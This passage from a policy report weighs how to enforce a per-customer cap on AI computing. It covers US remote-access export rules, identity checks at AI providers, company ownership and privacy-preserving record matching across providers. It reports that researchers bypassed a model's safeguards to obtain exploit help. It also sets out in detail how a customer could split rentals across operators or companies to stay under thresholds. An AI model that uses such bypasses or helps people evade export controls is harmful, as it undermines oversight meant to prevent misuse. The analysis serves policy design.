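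The yearly allowance was never tested in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the exception for small quantities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with the rental gap that Egan and Heim pointed out three years earlier. BIS (2026) said it was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

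A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to certain data centres outside the United States. This rule applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

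If a data centre starts to provide that much power to a restricted company after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to pass the threshold.

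| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks are a small order for a large AI company. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance was more than twice as high. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the allowance covered the chips that one recipient bought in a year, while the threshold covers the computing power that restricted companies can use at a given time.

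How much computation a customer can do below the threshold depends on how long it runs the chips. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the customer gets about 7.8 × 10²³ operations in a 30-day month and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A company could therefore stay just under the threshold and come close to the European Union's 10²⁵ operations within a year.

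The rule falls short of a cap in other ways. BIS considers applications case by case, so a restricted company may rent more than 12 million TPP with approval. Companies from other countries can rent as much as they like for their own purposes. According to National Law Review, the rule does not apply to chips in US data centres, because nobody has exported them.

Systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shop's product recommender, are also exempt. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify.

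BIS now requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a high risk that they will reach prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports.

### What suppliers must know and ask

The licence duty depends on what the supplier knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot escape the duty by avoiding the evidence. To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

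If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the recipient that a licence would be required to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.

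This presumption could be useful for a shared registry. A provider that knows nothing about a customer's other accounts normally has no reason to refuse a sale. If the law presumed that customers who won't disclose their other accounts are over the cap, they would have to disclose them or go without access. But the presumption would do little to stop customers from lying, because a data centre that gives a complete but false answer raises no obvious doubt.

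BIS also expects suppliers to check more than the company that signs the contract. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to that company. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and sells access to its model in China could be covered. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count towards the threshold or only the share that serves Chinese customers.

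Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) predicts that operators will have to rewrite contracts to find out who their customers' own customers are, because existing contracts may not require customers to disclose this. A registry that counted use through resellers would need similar contract terms.

### Existing customers and the older 50 per cent test

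A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, and a pending application is not enough.

The rule does not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Katten notes that the rule is also confusing about recommendation systems. Its text exempts them, but its preamble suggests that operators who serve them will also need a licence after 90 days.

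BIS says some of these operators were already breaking the law. A 2023 control restricts exports of advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now reads this to include chips in a data centre where such a company has remote use of more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

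The older test measures a customer's share of a data centre's computing power and has no minimum amount. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre, it has less than 1 million TPP but 60 per cent of the total, so the older control applies. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the same company could rent 50,000 without passing 50 per cent, and only the new threshold would apply. A cap based on shares would have the same weakness, since the largest providers could sell the most to a single customer.

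The legal basis for the new rule is uncertain too. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes the agency's support for the bill as a sign that it thought it needed a new law.

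### Renting from several operators

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators outside the United States. Each operator provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together they provide 55.4 million, more than four and a half times the threshold.

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, these are sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The test depends on how the sites are connected, not on whether they serve the same customer. None of the law firms describes a provision that adds up what the customer rents from unconnected operators. On this reading, none of the five operators needs a licence under the new threshold, and each can truthfully tell its chip supplier so.

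If a customer runs one job across all five sites, BIS might argue that the customer has linked them, since digital connections count. That argument would not cover a customer who runs separate jobs at each site. BIS would also find it hard to show that any one operator knew about the other four.

The customer still has to avoid the older control, the 50 per cent test. If one of the five operators has only 1,300 H100s, the customer's 700 are 54 per cent of that operator's total and the test applies. A careful customer would choose operators with at least 1,400 H100s, so that 700 is no more than half.

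Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule also does not make clear whether an operator has to combine the computing power it provides to different customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data centre, which gives each 7.9 million TPP and the two together 15.8 million. If the operator has to combine them, the threshold limits what it may provide to all restricted companies together. Two small customers could then trigger the licence requirement while the customer with 3,500 chips at five operators does not.

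BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and how the total is calculated. BIS could close the gap by counting all the computing power that a corporate group rents anywhere outside the United States, but somebody would then have to collect the figures.

Some of those figures may soon exist, because Katten advises operators to track the computing power each customer group uses across linked sites and compare it with the 12 million threshold. An operator that does this will have a running total for its own service, in a unit other operators also use.

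BIS will see few of these totals. Suppliers who claim the exemption for recommendation systems have to report the customer and the TPP it receives. Licence applications would presumably contain similar figures, but a customer who stays below the threshold at every operator doesn't need a licence.

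## Establishing who the customer is

Providers measure use by account, and one customer can hold many accounts. If the cap is 100 units a month and one person opens 20 accounts under different names, the registry will total each account's use correctly, but that person can still use 2,000 units a month.

### Why a limit per account fails

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur about networks of computers that belong to strangers. Douceur proved that a computer that knows two others only through their messages cannot tell whether they belong to different parties, unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party or the network meets conditions that he considered unrealistic at large scale.

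Without an authority to vouch for identities, a computer can set each identity a task that uses up resources, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants, rounded down. For example, if an AI provider required a $500 deposit for each account and did not check names, a student could afford one account, while a company with $5 million to spare could open 10,000.

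The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same resources from one test to the next and create any number of identities. If the provider refunded each deposit after a month and left the accounts open, the company could open another 10,000 with the same money.

Providers might instead accept a new customer if enough existing ones vouched for it. Douceur showed that if q vouchers are enough, an attacker with q accepted identities can create as many more as it likes. Honest vouchers can also be fooled if they don't coordinate their tests. Suppose 12 providers each accept any customer that three of them have tested. An attacker with the resources for only one identity could show a different name to each group of three in turn and end up with four identities that all 12 accept.

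The authority doesn't have to be an official identity agency. Some systems Douceur discussed identified computers by their network addresses, so they relied on the body that allocates addresses. He warned that such a system can fail when that body changes its practice for unrelated reasons. An AI provider that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies in the same way, and its per-customer limit weakens if they start selling numbers more cheaply.

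The computers in Douceur's proof can only exchange messages, but an AI provider can ask to see a passport. The government that issued the passport is then the trusted authority. The proof does not establish how well any authority limits each person to one identity, which depends on how identities are checked.

### Checking a person

A thorough check on an individual can have four steps.

1. Document. The customer photographs a government ID. The provider, or a firm it hires, looks for signs of forgery and reads the name, date of birth and document number.
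2. Live face check. The customer takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on the document. It may also look for a mask, a replayed video or a generated face. This step is meant to stop someone who has only a stolen document.
3. Payment method. A bank has usually identified the holder of a card, so the provider benefits from the bank's work. But one person can hold several cards, and some prepaid cards carry no name.
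4. Phone number. The customer types in a code sent by text message. This proves only that the customer can receive messages at that number.

A customer can pass all four steps twice. To detect this, the provider has to compare each new record with the earlier ones, checking for the same person as well as the same document. Someone with a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card has three genuine documents with different numbers. Only the name and date of birth, or the face, would connect them.

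The checks can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting an honest customer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a rate for either error in its guide to verification, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one forged application in 100. A forger who submits 1,000 applications can expect ten accounts, and so ten times the cap. Even one who submits 100 has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the same check wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest people, a provider with five million honest customers would turn away 100,000 of them.

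A provider can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Under a per-customer cap, the number of attempts matters as much as the error rate, because each false identity that passes the check gets another full allowance. A provider that allows unlimited new applications needs a far more accurate check than one that recognises a returning face or device.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

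Anthropic may ask users for a photo ID and a selfie when they want certain capabilities or during routine platform checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The ID can be a passport, driving licence or national identity card, but it must be the physical document, not a scan, screenshot or digital version. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Customers get several attempts, and Anthropic says a clearer photo or a different ID resolves most failures.

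Anthropic's privacy policy has covered these checks since 8 July 2026. According to CyberInsider, the policy allows Anthropic to collect images of identity documents, the details on them, photographs or videos of the user, and facial geometry templates (measurements of the face that software can compare). Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts (Free, Pro and Max). Business accounts have separate terms.

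OpenAI verifies people and businesses separately, and some products require both checks. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address, activities and sometimes a tax or registration number, and may compare these details with official records. An individual needs a physical government ID, may also need to take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation.

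That last rule comes close to the one-to-one link that Douceur's result requires, and it is stricter than OpenAI's earlier rule. In April 2025 an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in the Business Standard, so one person could have verified about four organisations a year without a forged document.

Both companies check only some of their customers. A person who fails OpenAI's check can keep using the access they already had, which is reasonable when verification unlocks an extra feature. Under a cap, however, people could get around the limit by opening many unverified accounts. Suppose verified customers may have 100 units a month and unverified accounts only one. Someone who opens 200 unverified accounts gets 200 units, twice the verified allowance. To prevent this, the registry would have to make unverified accounts hard or expensive to open, restrict them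 to weak models, or refuse them altogether.

Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result from age checks and keeps no personal data from them. This protects users' privacy, but it means the checks give a registry no identity against which to record a customer's total usage.

Anthropic promises not to share identity data except with firms that help it prevent fraud or where the law requires it. Persona also runs business checks for one of OpenAI's programmes, but its contract with Anthropic allows it to use Anthropic's data only for verification and fraud prevention. A registry would probably need new terms before it could use these records to link a customer's accounts at different providers.

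### Verification for security work

The most demanding checks apply to customers who want to use AI for hacking or defending against it. Ordinary versions of the leading models refuse many requests for this kind of help, but Anthropic and OpenAI relax some of these refusals for customers who prove who they are and why they need access.

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and other large organisations, which used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 partners had access at first. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, and each new partner had to meet its security requirements before starting.

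In October 2026 Anthropic set up three tiers open to applications and announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers that April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme's current tiers are Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's overview and onboarding guide.

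| Tier | Who can apply | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; a description of the security work; basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | All of the above, plus evidence of professional security testing, background checks on staff and tighter control of devices and networks |
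| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | All of the above, plus authority to test critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations: a business check and a review by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and single sign-on for staff |

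The tiers also determine which models a customer can use. Every Daybreak Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, but needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. With GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue customers get the same refusals as everyone else, and only Red customers get fewer.

Some of the evidence would be hard to fake. A security-testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can cite its accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. The one-year rule keeps out a company formed last week to get access, but not one bought or set up in advance. Other requirements, such as security controls, rest on the applicant's own attestation.

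Such checks take time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says high demand has slowed the latter. It could hardly examine every office and university this way, so a registry would need a much lighter check for ordinary customers.

### Whether approval carries over

Neither company says it accepts the other's approval. Each has its own application, and *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes OpenAI's own eligibility review, which follows Persona's business check. A security firm that wants both companies' models therefore has to apply twice.

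Approval may not cover all of a customer's accounts, even at a single provider. Anthropic treats a customer's Claude account and its developer account as separate organisations, and approval of one does not extend to the other. The same firm can therefore appear twice in one provider's records.

Approval extends to cloud platforms only when the customer asks. Someone who buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can link their cloud account to an Anthropic account by running a command that proves they administer the cloud account. Each customer can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects. OpenAI also has to approve customers who want Daybreak through Amazon. When customers link their accounts, a developer can connect one verified organisation to its purchases on several platforms, which a registry would also have to do.

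These customers have a reason to link their accounts, because each link gives them more access. Under a cap, each link would instead reduce how much they could buy, so a customer who connects ten cloud accounts to obtain a hacking tool may report only one of them to a registry. A registry might be able to use the same methods, but it could not expect the same cooperation.

### Which company is the customer

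If the cap applies to each legal entity (each separately registered company), a business can obtain another allowance by forming a new subsidiary. Registering a company is cheap in many countries. The business doesn't have to forge anything, because each new company gets a real name, address and registration number.

Suppose a parent company has subsidiaries in London, Toronto and Singapore, and the cap is 100 units a month. The parent uses 20 units, London 50, Toronto 40 and Singapore 30. The parent's sole owner also owns a separate consultancy that uses 25 units.

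| Counted unit | Whose use counts together | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Nobody's; each company has its own total | 20, 50, 40, 30 and 25 | All five are below the cap |
| Corporate group | The parent and its three subsidiaries | 140 | The group is 40 over; the consultancy is below the cap |
| Beneficial owner | All five companies | 165 | The owner is 65 over |

Counting customers by legal entity is the easiest method to administer, but it hardly limits a determined business. Counting by corporate group is harder to evade, because a new subsidiary shares the group's existing allowance. An owner can still avoid the group test by owning several companies with no parent company above them, as with the consultancy, but counting by beneficial owner would count those companies together.

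The beneficial owner can be hard to identify. Many laws set the ownership threshold at about 25 per cent of a company. If five partners each hold 20 per cent, none meets it, and a large listed company may have no owner who does. Rules often add a test of control for these cases, but control through a contract or a family tie is harder to prove than a shareholding.

Joint ventures raise another problem. Suppose the parent owns only 60 per cent of the Singapore company, and an unrelated firm owns the rest. If the registry assigns all use to the majority owner, all 30 units count towards the parent's group, and the minority partner can use AI through the venture without drawing on its own allowance. If the registry divides use by shareholding, the parent's group is counted as using 128 units and the partner's group 12. Dividing use is fairer, but the registry has to record every shareholding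 and update the totals when one changes.

Grouping can also be unfair. A holding company with 50 unrelated businesses would get the same allowance as one small firm, and a hospital it owned could lose access because a game studio in the same group had used too much. The corporate group still seems the best basic unit, with larger allowances for large groups and a beneficial-owner test for companies that share an owner but no parent. If the cap applied only to each legal entity, a customer could get around it by paying to register more companies.

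Current checks do not collect the ownership information needed to link related companies. The published lists of what a business should prepare for Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks include names, addresses and registration numbers, but not parents, subsidiaries or owners. OpenAI's risk screening may look into ownership, but the London, Toronto and Singapore companies could each supply everything on the lists and still appear unrelated.

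### Company identifiers and ownership registers

The legal entity identifier (LEI) could help show which companies belong to the same group. It is a 20-character code that identifies one company worldwide, under a system that financial regulators set up after the 2008 crisis. The public record for each code gives the company's name, address and registration number. It should also name the direct and ultimate parents that include the company in their accounts.

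If the London, Toronto and Singapore companies each gave the parent's LEI, the registry's operator could add up every record that carried that code without needing a complete map of the group. A customer's ultimate parent also matters under the US remote-access rule, but only because of where the parent has its headquarters.

Many companies outside finance have no LEI, however, so a registry would have to require large customers to get one. The system also permits gaps in the information about parent companies, and it identifies companies rather than the people who own them. The woman's consultancy would have its own LEI, and nothing in the record would connect it to her other companies.

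Ownership registers are meant to show who is behind a company. Britain requires most companies to name the people who hold more than 25 per cent of their shares or votes, and anyone can search the register. In the European Union, the Court of Justice struck down general public access in 2022 on privacy grounds, so an AI provider might have to show a legitimate interest before searching a register there. Registers also depend on honest filings. If a company lists a nominee (someone who stands in for the real owner), the register will mislead a provider that relies on it.

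Less information about company ownership is available in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In March 2025 the agency exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies registered to do business there. The database was never public, and the law gave access mainly to government agencies and to banks that had their customers' consent.

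An AI provider therefore cannot look up who owns a new Delaware company in a federal register. It has to ask the company, as Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers, and then find some way to check the answer.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to separate its users by identity almost immediately. On 9 June the company had released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

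At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order concerning two of its models. The order required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

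The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. The company had objected from the start that such a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a model from the public.

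Anthropic shut out its American users as well because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It already checked some customers' identity documents, but most users had never shown one. Many of the documents it accepted would not have established nationality, since a driving licence usually does not state the holder's citizenship. A foreign passport might not have shown whether its holder had to be shut out, because US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens.

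It was even harder to establish who was using the models through a business customer. A company might have built Fable 5 into its own software, which sent requests for staff of many nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could reach the models and find out whether foreign employees or contractors used them. Anthropic could not do this itself because it saw only the company's account.

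A cap on corporate groups would avoid much of this difficulty, because a provider would not need to know each employee's nationality. The provider could also check customers over several months before the cap took effect. But if any customers were still unchecked by then, it would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between cutting off legitimate users and serving people it could not identify.

The government first relaxed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June, when a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained on Mondaq. The letter did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved customers as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Because the government approved whole organisations, nobody had to sort their staff by nationality.

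Mayer Brown called the order's legal basis novel because Commerce had treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

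Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings of misuse. None of the published commitments required it to find out its users' nationality. The new privacy policy, which covers identity documents, took effect a week after Fable 5 returned. But PPC Land reported that Anthropic had published it on 8 June, four days before the order.

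## Matching one customer's records across providers

Two providers can each verify the same person correctly and still hold records that seem to describe two people. Suppose Catherine O'Neill opens an account at provider A with her passport. After moving house, she opens one at provider B as Kate ONeill with her driving licence. Unless someone links the two records, she has two allowances.

### Exact matching

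The simplest method is to look for an identifier that both records contain. If every provider stored the same number for each customer, a computer could compare their lists in seconds. But even public bodies rarely share such a number. *GUILD*, a guide to linking data sets, points out that schools, hospitals and the tax office in the UK each use a different one. Providers A and B recorded the numbers of two different documents, and O'Neill's passport number will probably change when she renews it.

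Without a shared number, the registry's operator could require names, birth dates and addresses to match exactly. In an example from *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015), two small files describe the same four people, but an exact comparison of first and last names finds only one of them. The other names differ because of capital letters, hyphens, nicknames and misspellings. Software can remove the apostrophe from O'Neill and look up Kate in a list of nicknames, but these corrections can't match a customer's old address to a new one.

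A larger test used records from English hospitals, which the National Health Service (NHS) linked by a fixed rule. The rule required the same sex and birth date, plus either the same NHS number or a matching combination of details that included the postcode. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data*, applied it to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a carefully checked register showed which admissions belonged to the same child. The rule missed 4.1 per cent of the true matches and falsely matched 0.2 per cent of the records that should have stayed separate. In about a third of the missed matches, both the NHS number and the postcode were different or missing.

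The same group tested the rule on general hospital records in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (2017). The rule missed 8.6 per cent of matches in the records from 1998 to 2003 but only 0.4 per cent in those from 2010 to 2015, when far more records included an NHS number. A shared identifier can therefore make exact matching work very well, but AI providers in different countries have no equivalent of the NHS number.

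### How probabilistic matching works

Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, set out a method that treats each field as evidence. It uses two probabilities for every field:

- m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors and changes of address lower it.
- u is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It is high for sex and very low for a full postcode.

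A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

The table gives weights for three fields. The birth-date values and the surname's u come from *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free record-linkage program Splink. The postcode values are the ones Hagger-Johnson and colleagues used for hospital records. The surname's m is an assumption.

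| Field | m | u | Score if it agrees | Score if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | +16.05 | −1.64 |

O'Neill's surname matches once the software removes the apostrophe, and so does her birth date, but her postcode differs because she moved. Her two records score 7.57 + 13.26 − 1.64 = 19.19. The different postcode subtracts only 1.64 points, because people often move, but a shared postcode would have added about 16, for a total of 36.88.

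The operator treats a pair of records that scores above an upper threshold as a match and a pair that scores below a lower threshold as two different people. Pairs in between need more evidence, usually from a human reviewer. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved their two-threshold rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any chosen rates of false and missed matches.

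The method can also give partial credit for names that nearly match. "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one letter out of six, so Sayers and colleagues score their similarity as 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also show how to give rare names more weight, since a shared surname is weaker evidence that two records belong to the same person when it is Smith than when it is unusual.

Adding the scores assumes that the fields are independent, and often they aren't. Twins who live together share a surname, a birth date and a postcode, so their records would score 36.88 even though they are two people. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues had to write special rules for multiple births.

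### Ten million customers and 50 million entries

A score of 19.19 means that this pattern of agreement is about 600,000 times more likely if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two. A large registry could still produce false matches at this score because it has so many pairs to compare. If providers submit 10 million customers and the registry already has 50 million entries, there are 5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Even a method that made only one false match per trillion pairs would make about 500.

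Matching on O'Neill's three fields would do far worse than that. Suppose each of the 10 million customers has exactly one true match among the entries. Using the values in the table, one in 2 million pairs of different people share a surname and birth date, which gives 250 million coincidental matches. Only about 3 million true pairs would look like O'Neill's, with the same surname and birth date but a new postcode. The chance that her two records belong to the same person is therefore about 1.2 per cent.

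If the postcode also had to match, about 2,500 coincidences and 6.3 million true pairs would remain, so more than 99.9 per cent of those matches would be correct, apart from cases like the twins. To find customers who have moved, the operator needs other evidence, such as a phone number or payment card that appears in both records. Human review could not replace that evidence, because checking 250 million pairs at one minute each would take more than 2,000 people a year.

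Operators usually sort records into blocks and compare only those in the same block, mainly to save computing time. Sayers and colleagues give the example of two files of 10,000 people spread evenly over ten regions, where blocking by region cuts 100 million comparisons to 10 million. A registry could block by year of birth, but it would then never compare a customer's two records if one had the wrong year. It would also still have to distinguish between different people in the same block whose details happened to match.

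Matching can work across a whole country. Researchers in Scotland linked 94 per cent of 4.9 million census records to the national health register, with an estimated false-match rate below 0.1 per cent, according to *Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people*. At these rates, a registry with 10 million customers could still leave 600,000 unmatched and match up to about 10,000 to the wrong person.

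### Who bears each kind of error

Raising the upper threshold reduces false matches, which harm the customer, but increases missed matches, which harm the people the cap was meant to protect. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer a high threshold, because false matches can lose them sales and missed matches can let them sell more than the cap allows.

The errors also affect some customers more than others. In the intensive-care records, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that Black children had about four times the odds of a false match and 3.6 times the odds of a missed match compared with white children. The false-match figure is based on about a hundred children. The NHS rule did not use names. A registry that did might have larger differences, because alternative spellings are especially common for names from ethnic minorities.

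The operator could limit the harm by acting on a doubtful match only if it would affect the cap. If O'Neill uses two units a month at A and three at B, the total is under the cap, so the operator doesn't need to know whether both records belong to the same person. The operator could compare only the 10,000 heaviest users with the 50 million entries, which would reduce the chance matches on surname and birth date from 250 million to 250,000. It could then ask those customers for another document before combining any totals. But this would miss customers who spread heavy use over many small accounts, and catching them is the main reason to have a shared registry.

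### Hashes and Bloom filters

Providers could encode customers' names, birth dates and addresses before sharing them. All of these methods could then work without a central file of the original details, which would be valuable to thieves.

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can calculate the text from the string. If A and B both hash a customer's passport number, the operator can see that the two strings match without seeing the number.

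Hashing is weak protection here because an attacker can guess the inputs. Splink notes that people born over a span of 30 years have only about 10,000 possible birth dates. With 50,000 surnames, that makes 500 million combinations. A computer that tests a million a second could hash them all in under nine minutes and look up each hash in the registry. A nine-digit document number, with a billion possible values, would take about 17 minutes.

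Providers can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, so an outsider cannot hash the guesses. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), written as advice to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, notes that keyed hashes also suit large files because a computer can index them. But if every provider needs the key, one careless or dishonest employee can expose the whole registry. The providers could leave the hashing to a separate body, but that body would see the raw details. Hashes, with or without a key, also bring back the problems of exact matching, because "Steele" and "Steel" give completely different strings.

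Bloom filters allow approximate matching. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. The provider splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters, so "Steele" becomes st, te, ee, el and le. Several hash functions turn each pair into positions in the row, and the provider changes the bits there to 1. "Steel" produces four of the same five pairs, so the two names' rows have most of their 1s in the same places. The operator can measure how similar two names are by counting the 1s their rows share.

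This technique is already used for medical records. *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014) describes a project that linked 26 million hospital admissions without losing accuracy. The Australian advice expresses more doubt about whether the technique works at large scale, because an operator has to compare the filters with one another instead of looking them up in an index.

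Bloom filters also leak information. A common name produces a common pattern, so an attacker who knows how often each name occurs can match patterns to names. The 2014 paper showed that this kind of attack can succeed even when one filter combines several fields. Operators can scramble the filters further, for example by folding each one in half and combining the halves. However, *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) warns that some stronger encodings can make matching less accurate.

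The same paper argues that the attacks have limited practical relevance because the attacker needs a very similar list of real names. That is less reassuring for an AI registry, because each large provider has such a list and others could steal it.

### Private set intersection

Two providers can also find their common customers without sharing their customer lists with anyone. A private set intersection is a calculation that reveals which items two parties both hold and hides the rest. A common version has four steps.

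1. Both providers use the same public method to turn each customer's identifier, x, into a number, H(x).
2. Provider A scrambles its numbers with a secret key, a, and sends them to B. Provider B scrambles its own with a secret key, b, and sends them to A.
3. Each provider scrambles the other's numbers again with its own key. B returns A's numbers in their original order.
4. A looks for numbers that appear in both lists. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so H(x)ᵃᵇ = H(x)ᵇᵃ, and a customer of both providers produces the same number twice.

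The calculation is fast enough for two large providers. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) reports 0.4 seconds for about a million items over a very fast connection and 56 seconds over a slow one. These times appear to leave out work that both sides do in advance, and other methods are faster overall under standard security assumptions. *DP-PSI* (2022) reports that running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of items, and describes its method as practical for up to 134 million.

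A poor choice of intersection method can still make matching slow. *Starlit* (2024), a fraud-detection system for a payment network and its banks, replaced its first method, which was 10 to 11 times slower than the new one.

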